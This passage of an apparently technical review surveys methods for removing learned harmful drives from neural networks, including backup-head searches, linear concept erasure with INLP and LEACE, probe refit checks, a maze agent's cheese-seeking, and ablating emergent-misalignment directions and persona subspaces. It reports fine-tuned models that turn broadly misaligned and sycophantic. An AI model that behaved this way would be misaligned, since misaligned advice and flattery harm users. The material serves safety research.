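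The remaining backups can also cover for each other, in which case it helps to measure each component's direct contribution. Suppose B takes over when A is ablated, and C takes over if B is ablated too. After A is ablated, ablating B has no total effect, but B's direct contribution has risen from 0 to 3. Ranking heads by this rise gave a ROC-AUC of 0.971 on the indirect object circuit, better than CoAx, though the comparison is somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues identified the backups in much the same way. If B and C both feed a neuron that is already saturated, their direct contributions may not change either, and the researcher has to ablate candidates in groups.

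Ablating more components does not always weaken a behaviour further. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Once the circuit was gone, the other heads raised the wrong name's logit relative to the correct one's, so ablating them too reversed part of the drop. The researcher should therefore measure the drive after every round and undo any round that strengthens it.

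### How the search can go wrong

CoAx returns a ranking for any primary set, so it gives no warning when the set is wrong. In GPT-2 small, a primary set of one correct name mover gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94, while a set of all three name movers plus four unrelated heads gave 0.74. A small set is safer than a large one that may include unrelated components. One way to check the new candidates is to ablate them together with the primary set. If they are backups, the joint damage should exceed the sum of the separate effects, as it did for the name movers and their backups but not for random heads.

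The choice of components also limits what the search can find. Gong and colleagues ranked attention heads, but much of the compensation in Chinchilla 7B came from MLP layers, which a search over heads would miss. A component as coarse as a layer may contain both a backup for the drive and a skill the model needs, in which case the growth in its effect could come from either. Finer components separate the two, but there are more of them to test, and the drive may be spread across so many that no single effect exceeds the threshold.

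General damage can also look like a backup. Removing the primary set puts the network in an unusual state, where further cuts may do more harm for reasons unrelated to the drive. Rescaling by layer normalisation is one source of such noise. When Gong and colleagues fixed the divisor at its values from the intact network, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983, mostly because the other heads appeared to grow less.

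The heads whose removal does the most damage may be the ones most important to the model's overall performance. With the name movers and the documented backups removed, the model still chose the right name 71% of the time. Removing the top eight heads from a gradient method instead of those backups reduced this to 18%, but it also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much. In a search for a drive, a cut like that could eliminate harmful answers by making all answers worse, so the researcher should check predictions on unrelated text in every round.

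Finally, a backup may not show up on the prompts used in the search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models predict whether a sentence will continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm. They found a circuit for this in each model, deleted it and repeated the search on what was left, but found no strong second circuit. This is evidence against a compact backup, but the search could have missed redundancy spread over many weak connections.

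The same circuits did much worse when Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the kind of noun expected. The circuits chose correctly between 5% and 52% of the time, while the full models were correct 84% to 94% of the time, so other parts of the models must have been handling the new cases. A developer who had cut only the original circuit might therefore find the ability intact on the new sentences, although the study did not test this. After searching for a drive's backups, developers should repeat the last round of measurements on a different kind of prompt.

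### Starting without a known circuit

Gong and colleagues treat finding the primary set as a separate problem. They could use the name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified by working out the circuit for one narrow task by hand, but such a circuit is rarely available for a learned drive.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is closer to a drive than name copying is. The experiments ablated 96 attention heads in six layers, along with some pairs and groups. Twenty-six heads mattered at least 1.5 times as much for one form of sycophancy as for the other two, which had no such heads of their own. One head that mattered when ablated had looked unremarkable on all six measures of attention and output used to screen the heads, so a researcher who chose the primary set from those measures would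 have missed it.

A researcher can begin with the components that contribute most directly to harmful answers in the intact model, since a large contribution can be visible even when ablation has little effect. The result from GPT-2 small suggests that this starting set can be incomplete, as long as it contains few irrelevant components. The researcher can then repeat the search from several starting sets. Components that keep appearing are the best candidates for a joint ablation. If each starting set leads to a different list, the sets may be wrong, or the drive may be spread across too many components for a search over single components to find it.

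## Erasing a direction and checking that its information is gone

When a drive is spread over too many components to remove one at a time, a researcher can try to erase the information those components share. Projecting a direction out of the activations, as described in the first section, removes everything along that direction, but the same information may also lie along other directions.

Researchers look for leftover information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property. The probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If it does clearly better than chance on new examples, the activations contain the property in a form that is easy to read. The probe's weights also define a direction, and researchers commonly project that direction out to see whether the model's behaviour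 changes. They often take a large change to mean that the model depends on the property, and no change to mean that it does not.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) uses a two-coordinate example to argue that neither conclusion follows. Let y be +1 when a model is about to give a harmful answer and −1 when it isn't, and suppose the network stores y twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first coordinate predicts y perfectly. Projecting out its direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now always gets zero, but a new probe trained on h′ predicts y perfectly from the second coordinate.

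The harmful answers stop if the later layers use the first coordinate. If those layers use the second, the answers continue even though they depend on y. The network still holds y in both cases, so the researcher has not seen what the model does without it. Training a fresh probe on the edited activations, called a refit check here, tests whether y can still be recovered.

### Refitted probes in small models

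Jiang ran this check on four-layer models of five designs, including a transformer and Mamba, which keeps a running state instead of using attention. The models learned to track whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones (parity), how a series of moves has rearranged three objects (permutation), and how many brackets are open (bracket depth).

In 58 of the 60 trained models, a probe refitted after the ablation came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000. For parity in Mamba's last layer, the original probe had an accuracy of 0.987 and the refitted one 0.988. The ablation reduced the models' accuracy on the bracket-depth task by close to a third, so even a substantial loss of performance doesn't show that the information is gone.

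### Removing directions until no probe works

If one direction is not enough, the researcher can keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights multiply to zero.
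3. Train a new classifier on what is left.
4. Repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.
5. Combine all the removed directions into one projection.

For h = (y, y), the first round removes the first coordinate and the second removes the other. With a yes-or-no property, each round removes one direction, perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on gender in word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. A linear classifier initially separated male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing learned directions also worked better than removing ones chosen by intuition. Ten rounds of the method reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten intuitive directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it to 80.7%.

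Jiang used the same method to remove whole subspaces from the small models. The loss is given in relative accuracy, as the share of the model's advantage over chance that the ablation destroys. For parity and permutation, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of model design and task. Removing random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of at most 0.039. Jiang contrasts the large subspace losses with those from removing single directions, reported as at most 4.9% on these tasks. However, the paper's appendix also lists single-direction losses of 19% and 32% for two of the parity models, so the contrast may be less sharp than the main text suggests.

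The subspace results are good evidence that the models relied on the removed directions, but weaker evidence about what a model does without the information, because the erasure was often incomplete. Jiang stopped after 100 directions, and in seven of the ten combinations at least some models reached that limit. In the LSTM, a recurrent design, a newly trained probe could still predict parity with 86% accuracy after the removal, yet the model had lost 0.965 of its relative accuracy. Most of the information remained in a form that the rest of the model couldn't use.

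Erasure was harder still in pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, which have 768 coordinates per token instead of 128. Even with a limit of 256 directions, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. On parity, partial erasure lowered the two models' relative accuracy by 0.89 and 0.71, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces. On bracket depth, removing 256 random directions from the larger model lowered its relative accuracy by 0.418, so much of the damage on that task could come from the number of directions removed.

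One small Mamba model gave the opposite result. Removing 23 directions brought a fresh parity probe down to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the model still solved the task as well as before. This is odd because the edit was at the model's last layer, followed only by normalisation and the output head. Normalisation may have turned information that the probe could not read into a form that the output head could, or the probe may have missed something. We can't tell which from one model, but the result does show that behaviour can stay the same even when a probe fails.

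### Erasing a property in one step

Iterative nullspace projection removes the directions that classifiers use to predict a property, which may differ from the directions along which the property shifts the activations. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses that shift to choose what to remove. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class.

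One half of the proof assumes that every class has the same average activation. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so the predictor gives every class the same average output. The error measures normally used to train probes are convex, so a constant output equal to that average has an expected error no higher than the predictor's.

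LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, in the sense of mean squared distance. For a property with two classes, the general formula reduces to

x′ = x − c(x) · d, with c(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

where d is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The number c(x) measures how strongly the property is present, using the most reliable linear reading. The formula then subtracts that amount along d, the direction in which the property moves the activations.

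Suppose the second coordinate in the earlier example also carries some unrelated information n, which averages zero, so that h = (y, y + n). The most reliable reading of y uses only the first coordinate. Projecting out that direction gives (0, y + n), which still contains y. LEACE measures y in the first coordinate but subtracts it from both, which gives (0, n). The property is gone and the unrelated information is intact. (This assumes that y is +1 and −1 equally often.)

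LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no property, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Removing the difference between the class averages by ordinary projection gives the same guarantee against linear probes but changes the activations more. The misalignment direction from the first section is a difference of this kind, so removing it should defeat linear probes at the layer and on the kind of text that researchers used to compute it.

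*LEACE* compares the closed-form method with iterative projection for erasing part of speech in the language model BERT, using 18 classes such as noun and verb.

| | Iterative nullspace projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Directions removed | 360 | 17 |
| Linear readability afterwards | Above the majority guess after 20 rounds | None on the data used for fitting |
| Layer where the edit most disturbs word prediction | 6 | 11 |

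The last row shows how removing many dimensions can mislead. The iterative method suggests that BERT relies on part-of-speech information most in the middle of the network, while LEACE suggests that it does so near the end. The paper argues that the iterative result is hard to trust because the hundreds of dimensions removed contain much besides part-of-speech information.

### What a linear guarantee leaves out

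Neither method prevents nonlinear computation from recovering the erased information, and most of a transformer's computation is nonlinear. After the 35 rounds, a linear classifier could no longer predict gender from the word vectors, but Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same vectors, and it predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

LEACE can also miss information. Suppose an activation is 0 before a harmless answer, but before a harmful one it is 1 if the prompt is about coding and −1 otherwise. If harmful answers are equally common on both kinds of prompt, the average activation is 0 for harmful and harmless answers alike, so LEACE removes nothing. A neuron that responds to any departure from 0 would still detect every harmful answer, and a linear probe trained only on coding prompts would still detect the harmful answers on those prompts.

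*Erasing the Wrong Thing* draws the same distinction between erasing a property from a whole dataset and erasing it within each group. Ravfogel and colleagues had met this problem in biographies, where gender might still be detectable among nurses after it was no longer detectable across all professions, so they trained each round's classifier on a single profession. Someone erasing a drive could likewise refit the probe separately on each kind of prompt. This might catch drives that appear only with certain cues, as in the models that Dubiński and colleagues repaired with harmless chat.

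Stronger erasure is possible, but it can also remove useful information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that aims to stop nonlinear readers as well, and finds that the property becomes steadily harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information the network needs. *LEACE* reviews earlier nonlinear erasers that protected against one kind of reader but not another. It conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear reader without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

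Even a precise linear edit can damage a skill whose direction is close to the drive's. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, projecting out the drive shrinks the skill's vector to √(1 − ρ²) of its length, or 44% when ρ is 0.9. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a slanted projection can remove one direction and leave the other untouched, but only by stretching some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). That factor is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99, so the edit could turn previously harmless noise into a problem.

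### Information a model holds and information it uses

A probe can find a property that the model never uses. To test whether BERT uses particular linguistic properties, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased them from its activations by iterative nullspace projection and measured how well the model then predicted words. The words being predicted were in the model's input, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

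Erasing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. BERT therefore used this information. Probes could also tell where phrases began, with 85.1% accuracy, but erasing that property raised word-prediction accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, how accurately a probe could read a property had almost no relation to how much erasing it affected word prediction.

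Elazar and colleagues added a second control for properties correlated with the target. They gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output stage. When they restored parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, which suggests that the loss came from that property. When they restored grammatical relations between words, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%. Erasing those relations had removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy to 12.3%, so the erasure had evidently removed far more than grammar.

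The result of a refit check on a drive also depends on what the probe predicts. A probe trained to tell harmful text from harmless text may succeed even after the drive is completely removed, because a harmless model can still recognise harm and may need to in order to avoid it. A better probe predicts, from the activations before the answer begins, whether the model will give a harmful answer. Its labels should come from the original model, since an edited model that never misbehaves provides no harmful examples. Even then, a successful probe may only be detecting the prompts that used to trigger the drive.

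The check is most informative when considered alongside the model's behaviour. If the harmful answers stop but a fresh probe still succeeds, the model may hold the old signal in a form that later training could reconnect. If the probe fails but the harmful answers continue, the drive depends on something the probe doesn't capture. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, lists three possibilities: nonlinear encoding, information spread over other units, and effects that later computation has already absorbed.

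### Editing one layer or every layer

After an edit removes a property from one layer, the next layer can write it back. It can recompute the property from other features in the residual stream, and attention heads can copy it from tokens that the edit did not touch. An MLP layer can also convert a nonlinear remnant of the property into linear form.

Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time and trained probes on the layers after it. Later probes lost about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the edit was in the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points when it was further up. The pattern was reversed when BERT had to predict a hidden word, and after an edit at the second layer the later probes reached no more than 42.1%. BERT has many chances to recompute the part of speech when the word is in its input, but only the context to work from when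 the word is hidden.

Erased information can return within a layer. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, studied a transformer that estimates the distances of galaxies. They used LEACE to erase a measure of each galaxy's spatial extent after the first block, but a linear probe could read it again one layer later. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, erased an interaction term at an early layer and found that the network had rebuilt it to 99 to 100% of its original size by the final layer. The paper concludes that the network keeps recreating the term from its sources, and recommends erasing late, where few layers remain to rebuild it. If the target is a drive, though, earlier layers may have acted on the signal before a late edit removes it.

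Removing more directions can also prevent a model from rebuilding the erased information. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, removing one concept's direction during the second loop changed none of 42 answers, while removing ten directions in the same loop left only 6 unchanged. Removing ten random directions left at least 87% of answers unchanged in every model tested, so the number of directions removed does not alone explain the loss. The paper interprets these results to mean that the next loop could reconstruct what was lost when one direction was removed, but not when ten were.

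The alternative is to edit every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this to a direction associated with a language model's responses derailing, projecting it out at all 80 layers so that no layer could write it back. Most of the derailments disappeared, but 9 remained in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other. This may be partly because the direction came from layer 40, and a behaviour can lie along different directions at different layers.

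*LEACE* avoids this limitation with concept scrubbing, which fits a separate edit for each layer. Each edit changes the activations that the next layer receives. If a researcher fitted all the edits on the intact model and then applied them together, the later ones would be calibrated for activations that no longer occur. Concept scrubbing therefore fits and applies the first edit, runs the next layer on the result, fits the second edit there, and continues this way through the network.

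Scrubbing part-of-speech information from every layer made the models much worse at predicting text. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing by word frequencies alone. Some of this increase is expected, since text is harder to predict without information that distinguishes nouns from verbs. The increase also depends on the erasure method, since an older one with the same linear guarantee raised LLaMA's loss to 3.24. Iterative projection removes so many dimensions that, according to the paper, using it at several layers turns the output into gibberish.

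Scrubbing a narrow drive may do much less damage than scrubbing parts of speech, which matter for nearly every word. *LEACE* does not settle this and calls for tests on narrower concepts with measures of behaviour. Until such tests exist, a developer who edits every layer should compare the damage on unrelated text with the damage from random edits at the same layers.

### How many directions have to go

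Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their experiments on word embeddings that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the gender experiments with a single projection along the difference between the class averages. This made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of iterative projection had, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

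The two findings are compatible. A classifier may be able to read a property from any one of many directions even though the property shifts the activations along only one line. The number of rounds that iterative projection needs therefore depends partly on the method. The same applies to Jiang's models. Parity is a yes-or-no property, so in principle LEACE could make it linearly unreadable at a given layer by removing one direction, whereas iterative projection often reached its limit of 100. Jiang did not try LEACE, and it is unknown whether the smaller edit would have stopped the models from solving the task.

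A behaviour can also have a shared component and several separate ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that different kinds of refusal share a large component, but that removing a direction derived from safety refusals left other kinds partly intact.

Finding many directions that carry a drive therefore does not prove that a developer must remove them all. Some may be copies of a signal that an earlier layer writes once, so removing that signal at its source would remove the copies too. Others may be readable by a probe but unused by the model, like the phrase boundaries in BERT. A developer can reasonably start with the smallest edit that makes a newly trained probe fail at the chosen layer, and widen it only if the drive persists or later layers restore the signal.

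## Editing two learned drives: cheese-seeking and emergent misalignment

Most of the experiments so far ablated a skill, such as copying a name or continuing a sequence. Two lines of work come closer to removing a drive. One concerns a small network that learned to seek cheese in mazes, and the other concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

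### A maze agent that learned two drives

The maze agent is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. It takes an image of a maze as input and at each step moves in one of four directions or stays put. Langosco and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 generated mazes, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 region of the maze, so heading for the corner would work about as well as heading for the cheese.

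Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, moved the cheese to see whether the agent had learned to seek the cheese or the top-right corner. It had learned both, and went to the cheese in some mazes but ignored it and headed for the corner in others.

They then examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice depends partly on the layout of the maze. Even after they accounted for the number of steps, the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance from the fork was short.

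To find where the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through it. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. They moved the cheese around, inspected the grids by eye and picked out 11 channels whose positive activations followed the cheese.

Mini and colleagues chose the 11 channels by eye, then tested their causal effect by replacing their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Over 200 mazes, it changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly by carrying the location of the cheese, but they seem to carry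 a little other information too.

### Redirecting the agent

Mini and colleagues next gave the agent a false cheese location by setting a single activation in one of the channels, channel 55, to +5.5. Although the layer has 32,768 activations, changing this one often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. The edit sometimes failed, especially for targets far from the agent's usual route to the top-right corner.

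To compare edits, they used a normalised path probability. For a direct path of n moves, to which the agent assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is

path probability = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

The result is a typical probability per move, so a path does not score lower just because it is long. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average path probability of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. This difference compounds over a path because the probabilities multiply. At a constant 0.647 per move, the agent would follow a ten-move path about 1.3% of the time, compared with about 2.6% at 0.695.

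Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. That is plausible, but the edit wrote only one positive value into each channel, while real cheese may produce a more detailed pattern across the 11 grids. The edit could therefore fall short even if those channels carried all the network's information about the cheese. A cleaner test would copy into the 11 channels the exact activations that real cheese on the target square produces in the same maze. Any remaining shortfall would have to come from other channels in the layer.

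These edits redirected the drive without removing it. The agent still sought cheese, but in a place where there was none.

### Hiding the cheese from the agent

Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments comes closer to switching the drive off. They ran the network at the starting square of a maze, once with the cheese present and once without it. The difference between the two runs' activations, across all 128 channels, was the "cheese vector", which they then subtracted from the activations whenever the network ran on that maze. Over 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork.

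At the starting square, the reason is simple arithmetic:

with cheese − (with cheese − without cheese) = without cheese

Before the agent moves, the subtraction gives the later layers exactly the input they would receive in a maze with no cheese. After the agent moves, the match is only approximate, but Mini and colleagues found that the subtraction often has the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. They also did not need to identify every cheese-tracking channel, because the subtraction covers the whole layer.

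But an agent that cannot see the cheese may still be disposed to seek it. The weights that turn a cheese location into moves are unchanged, and the agent would presumably pursue any cheese that the subtraction did not hide. The subtraction suppresses the drive, in the sense described in the first section, by acting on its input.

The corner-seeking drive was harder to weaken. Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the top-right corner, and adding it made the agent more likely to go there. To their surprise, subtracting it did not have the reverse effect. Other signals may already have been enough to send the agent to the corner, though Mini and colleagues did not test this. Subtracting the cheese vector did reduce cheese-seeking, but adding it did not increase it. A vector that strengthens a drive when added therefore may not weaken it when subtracted.

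### One direction for emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence that a simple ablation can nearly eliminate a drive comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues. The first section's figures on projecting out a direction come from this paper's experiments. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* summarises those experiments in more detail.

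Soligo and colleagues studied several misaligned models, fine-tuned from the same model on different narrow datasets. For each, they computed a misalignment direction from differences in average activations. The directions were similar, with cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

Projecting out the misalignment direction from layer 24 of one model reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25% when done at every layer, and to 4% when done only at layer 24. Projecting out the same direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data with other settings.

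The single-layer result bears on self-repair because all the layers after the edit at layer 24 could write the direction back. The difference between 4% and 0.25% may reflect some rebuilding, but the network evidently did not restore most of the drive. Soligo and colleagues noted, however, that the success of one direction does not rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions.

The same ablation on the adapter's weights had lowered the rate only to 13%. In a model whose adapter could write along just one direction, that direction was nearly perpendicular to the misalignment direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. This suggests that ablating the weights had less effect because the adapter mostly writes along other directions, and later layers turn its output into the misalignment direction. A developer who finds a direction in the activations therefore cannot assume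 that the fine-tuned weights write along it.

Cutting individual components has been less effective than cutting this direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tests three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. For each version, it copies the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measures how far this moves the activations along the misalignment direction. It ranks 368 heads this way and selects the top five, then replaces their outputs in the misaligned version with those of the same heads in the original model on the same text. These are unusually good replacement values because the original model lacks the drive but otherwise processes text in much the same way.

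| Narrow training data | Misaligned answers, intact | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The first two columns of figures each come from 144 answers to nine prompts, and the last column averages results from ten random sets of heads. The selected heads clearly matter, and three of them appear in the top five for all three versions. But replacing the selected heads still left between a quarter and three fifths of the misalignment. The remainder could come from heads below the top five, from MLP layers, which the search excluded, or from components that took over after the replacement. The experiments did not measure how the other components' contributions changed, so they cannot distinguish these explanations.

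### A persona subspace that predates the drive

Soligo and colleagues computed their direction from models that were already misaligned. Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, the sole author of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a related structure before any misalignment existed. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and 5,120 numbers per token. The procedure has four steps:

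1. Let the model answer a question under a neutral instruction.
2. Run the model over that same answer twice, once after an instruction that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that describes the writer as careful.
3. Average the activations over the answer in each run and subtract the careful average from the reckless one.
4. Repeat this for 12 questions and keep the four directions that account for most of the differences.

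The answer is the same in both runs, so the difference reflects the description of the writer, not the answer's content. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code and obtained similar subspaces. Their average overlap was 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a subspace computed the same way for writing style.

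For the interventions, Nadaf used a four-dimensional version of this persona subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. In one experiment, Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction to the activations of the original model, which had received no harmful fine-tuning. At a dose of 0.1, the added vector is one tenth as long as a typical activation vector at that layer.

| Dose | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
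|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 19.8% | 45.4% |

A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any of these doses. At a dose of 0.30, the original model gave misaligned answers more often than a model fine-tuned on bad advice. At much higher doses, most answers became incoherent.

The original model can therefore behave badly if something pushes its activations far enough in this direction, though it does not do so by itself. Fine-tuning may add the push without building the rest of the mechanism. If so, removing the drive would require removing the push but not necessarily the subspace.

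### Projection during and after fine-tuning

Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting the persona subspace out of the activations at the three layers. Nadaf kept the projection on throughout training and switched it off before testing, so the test measures what the weights learned without access to the subspace, not the effect of continued suppression.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
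|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace projected out during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no projection |
| Random subspace projected out during fine-tuning | 27.5% | 27.7% with no projection |
| Persona subspace projected out after fine-tuning | 17.7% | 27.9% with no projection |
| Random subspace projected out after fine-tuning | 28.2% | 27.9% with no projection |
| Weight updates kept out of the persona subspace | 26.6% | 26.7% with no filter |
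| Weight updates confined to the persona subspace | 11.5% | 26.7% with no filter |

Models fine-tuned with the projection gave no misaligned answers in 2,100 attempts across three training runs. The misalignment rate was zero at every checkpoint, so misalignment did not appear early and then fade. When Nadaf used extreme-sports data, the rate was again 0.0%, compared with 25.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. After a second pass through the financial data, the rate was only 0.02%, whereas misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning under the softer training penalty in *BLOCK-EM* (2026).

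The random control has two weaknesses. It matches the persona subspace in size and position, but a random four-dimensional subspace holds very little of what the model normally writes. Nadaf acknowledges that a fairer control would remove a subspace the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace. The control also uses only one random draw.

Projecting the subspace out of a model that was already misaligned worked much less well. It lowered the rate from 27.9% to 17.7%, a 36% reduction (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Nadaf suggests that the finished drive may also use other routes, or that projection may be weaker after training than during it.

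The 2025 results suggest a third explanation, that the ablated directions may miss part of what the learned drive uses. Soligo and colleagues removed about three quarters of the misalignment with one direction at one layer, while Nadaf removed about a third with four directions at each of three layers, so the number of directions and layers cannot explain the difference. The source of the directions might explain it, because Soligo and colleagues computed theirs from misaligned models, whereas Nadaf's came from instructions given to the original model. The two papers used different tests, so the comparison is only rough.

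For the last two rows of the table, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream and filtered each weight update. Removing the part of each update that lay along the persona subspace made no difference, while keeping only that part still produced 11.5% misaligned answers. Training could therefore instill some of the drive by writing along the subspace, but it did not need to. Each figure comes from a separately trained model, so although training can produce the drive in more than one way, a finished model need not contain a backup.

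### The narrow behaviour disappeared too

Before the experiment, Nadaf set a condition for calling the projection a targeted edit. The model should still give risky financial advice, the narrow behaviour in its training data, at a rate within 5 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning. The model gave such advice 90.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0% of the time after fine-tuning under the projection.

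Perhaps giving reckless financial advice is itself an expression of the drive, in which case no edit could remove the drive and keep the advice. But the projection might also have prevented the model from portraying any bad character, or from learning the narrow behaviour in the data at all. The 0.0% rate of broad misalignment would then be much less impressive, since a model that never learned the narrow behaviour has nothing to generalise.

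Under the same projection, a model fine-tuned on a harmless task still scored 100% on that task, but this is little reassurance because Nadaf measured success on the narrow task with the same alignment score used to measure misalignment. A model that gives only aligned answers therefore automatically passes a harmless task and fails a harmful one. A better test would ask the model to write a villain's dialogue or explain how a piece of malware works. Nadaf used such a test in other experiments, but not on this model.

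Related experiments partly address the doubt. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) also projected out a persona direction while fine-tuning other sizes of Qwen2.5. According to Nadaf's summary, this lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% in a model trained on insecure code, compared with 4.4% for a random direction, and the model kept the coding skill it had learned. When training could change all the weights, the projection lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Projection can therefore reduce the broad drive without abolishing the narrow skill, but it did not eliminate the drive in these experiments.

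### Three edits to the weights

A developer with a misaligned model would rather edit its weights once than retrain it or project something out every time it runs. Nadaf tried three such edits and measured a margin after each, the log-probability of a prepared misaligned answer minus that of a prepared aligned answer of similar length. The margin is in nats, the units of natural logarithms, and a higher margin favours misalignment. Nadaf did not count misaligned answers after any of the edits.

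One edit subtracted the part of the adapter lying along the persona subspace in each of three misaligned models. The full adapters had raised the margin by about 30 nats, and the edit lowered it by between 0.03 and 0.15 nats, at most 0.5% of that rise. The small effect is unsurprising, because the subtracted part made up only about 0.3% of the adapter by size.

In another edit, Nadaf tried to separate a model's standing tendency to be misaligned from its ability to portray a bad character on request. Nadaf computed a direction for each, removed the overlap, and cut the rest of the misalignment direction out of six matrices. The margin fell by 0.23 nats for misalignment and by 0.46 nats for portraying bad characters. The edit was meant to reduce misalignment more, although the difference between the two drops is well within the uncertainty.

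The remaining edit projected the persona subspace itself out of the same six matrices, the attention and MLP output matrices of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf then tested how easily the behaviour came back.

Only the adapter edit involved models that had the drive. Nadaf made the other two edits in the original model, which does not misbehave on ordinary prompts, so they can show that a capacity for misalignment survives an edit, but not that a learned drive does.

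### How large a dose revives the behaviour

The test is called a reconstitution test. It starts from the idea that a suppressed behaviour should be easy to bring back and a removed one should be hard. Nadaf carried it out as follows:

1. Add the leading persona direction to the unedited model's activations in increasing doses, and record the margin at each dose.
2. Find the onset dose, the smallest dose that raises the margin by at least 4 nats above its value at zero dose.
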